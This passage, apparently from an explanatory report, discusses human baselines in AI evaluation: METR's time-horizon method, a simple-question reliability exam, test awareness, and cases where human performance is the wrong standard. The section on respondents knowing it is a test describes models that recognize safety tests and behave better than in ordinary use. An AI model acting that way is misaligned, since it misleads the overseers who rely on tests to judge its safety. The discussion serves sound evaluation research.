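Three reports from one season are weak evidence about current practice, and Reed and colleagues' impression is that reports have become more detailed over time. But incomplete reporting was still common in 2026. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks and found that 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result, such as a generation or prompt setting. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Even a careful human baseline is of limited use if readers don't know how the developer obtained the model's score.

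### Measuring tasks by how long people take

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses people's working time as its baseline. In the method it published in 2025, skilled professionals attempted tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity while METR recorded how long they took. METR generally took a task's length to be the geometric mean of the successful attempts. A model's time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve gives it a 50% chance of success:

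chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / time horizon)^β)

β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When the task length equals the time horizon, the formula gives one half whatever the value of β.

Failed human attempts don't count toward a task's length. This is reasonable because someone may give up out of boredom or for lack of the right background, but it can also make a task look shorter than it is. Suppose four people try a task. Two finish, in 2 and 4.5 hours, and two give up after 8. The geometric mean of the successful times is √(2 × 4.5), or 3 hours. If the two who gave up would each have needed 12 hours, the mean for all four would be 6 hours. Underestimating task lengths also leads to underestimating the model's time horizon.

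In this example, only half of the people finished the task, so a model that completes it on half of its attempts has matched their success rate. The 50% doesn't mean that the model is half as reliable as a person.

Timing people on long tasks is expensive. At $200 an hour, the rate in the invented STREAM example, one 40-hour attempt costs $8,000 whether or not the person finishes.

### An exam that people find easy

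*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliably models can do simple tasks. It gave 18 models 544 elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. To pass a family, a model has to answer each of its four questions correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

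The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try but passed only 85.8% of the families on average. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, answering 97.8% of the questions correctly and passing 92.4% of the families. If its mistakes had been spread at random, it would have passed only about 70% of the families (0.978¹⁶), so it must have made most of them in the same few families. Across all 18 models, errors of visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text.

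The human result comes from a less demanding test, in which people did not have to give 16 correct answers. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that at least three of four people answered each original question correctly, and that people averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. That average should be compared with the models' 96% to 98%, and by that measure the best models did better than people. The comparison is rough because the models' scores include the variants.

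If people got 90.8% of all the questions right, their score under the stricter rule could still vary widely, depending on how their mistakes were spread across the families. They would pass about 21% of the families if their mistakes were random, and about 91% if each person got every question wrong in some families and every question right in the others.

If the 90.8% covers the 136 original questions in the final exam, one of the four people was wrong on about 50 of them and all four were right on the other 86. Treating their answers as four attempts by one respondent would give a score of 63%, with only four correct answers needed instead of 16. But this mixes differences between people with inconsistency within one person. Someone with good eyesight and patience might pass nearly every family.

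The researchers also chose questions in a way that favored people. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong and at least three of the four people got it right. If every person had an 87% chance of answering any question correctly, removing the questions that two or more people missed would raise the human score to about 91%, close to the reported figure. New participants would still get 87% right on the remaining questions.

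A person who sees the same question four times in a row will remember the answer, so researchers giving people the full test could spread the attempts over several weeks and mix the variants with other questions. The results would show whether models are less consistent than people.

### When respondents know it is a test

People in a baseline study normally know that researchers are testing them, and a bonus for high scores gives them a reason to concentrate, so they may do better than they would in ordinary work. Models can sometimes recognize a test too. The reporting framework that Reuel and colleagues drew from 52 papers lists such awareness, along with contamination and gaming, among the issues to address before an evaluation begins.

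Recognizing a test matters more when it measures safe behavior than when everyone is trying to get the right answer anyway, because a model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. The same problem affects studies of people, such as the hiring experiment with AI advice, though correspondence audits avoid it.

A researcher can look for the effect in a model by presenting the same request once as an obvious test and once as ordinary work. A difference in behavior would show that the presentation matters. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, since the model might have recognized both versions as tests.

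### When people are the wrong standard

A human baseline is the right standard for deciding whether a model should take over work from people. If people make mistakes in 10% of cases and a model in 5%, a rule that no model may exceed 1% would leave the work to people, who make more mistakes. Human scores also change slowly. McCaslin and colleagues warn that when developers compare new models only with other models, the reference point can rise gradually until a dangerous level of ability looks normal.

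Matching people is too low a standard when people do badly. In the oversight study, Sonnet's 65.3% accuracy beat the human score, but a checker that is wrong in about a third of cases is still a poor safeguard. Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that small error rates also add up when a model works through many steps without supervision. If each step succeeds 97% of the time, independently of the others, a task with 23 steps fails slightly more often than it succeeds.

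Expert performance can also be the wrong standard for judging the risk from a model's dangerous knowledge. Many of the scenarios that worry McCaslin and colleagues involve a novice who uses a model to do what only trained experts could do before. A model may help by supplying knowledge the novice lacks, even if it scores well below an expert. Scoring below human experts, which Reed and colleagues describe as a natural threshold for ruling out risk, may therefore not rule out this one. A trial that compares novices with and without the model would test more directly whether it helps them.

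Average error rates are an especially misleading way to compare people with a model when a few errors do most of the harm. This can happen when one severe error does as much harm as 100 ordinary ones.

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 999 | 490 |
| Severe errors | 1 | 10 |
| All errors | 1,000 | 500 |
| Harm, in ordinary errors | 1,099 | 1,490 |

The model makes half as many errors but does about a third more harm. A separate limit on severe errors would rule it out, though checking such a limit takes many test cases. To show with 95% confidence that severe errors occur in fewer than one in 10,000 cases, a developer would need about 30,000 independent test cases with no severe errors. Measuring how often people make such errors would take at least as many human answers, so the rarest and worst errors may have no usable human baseline.
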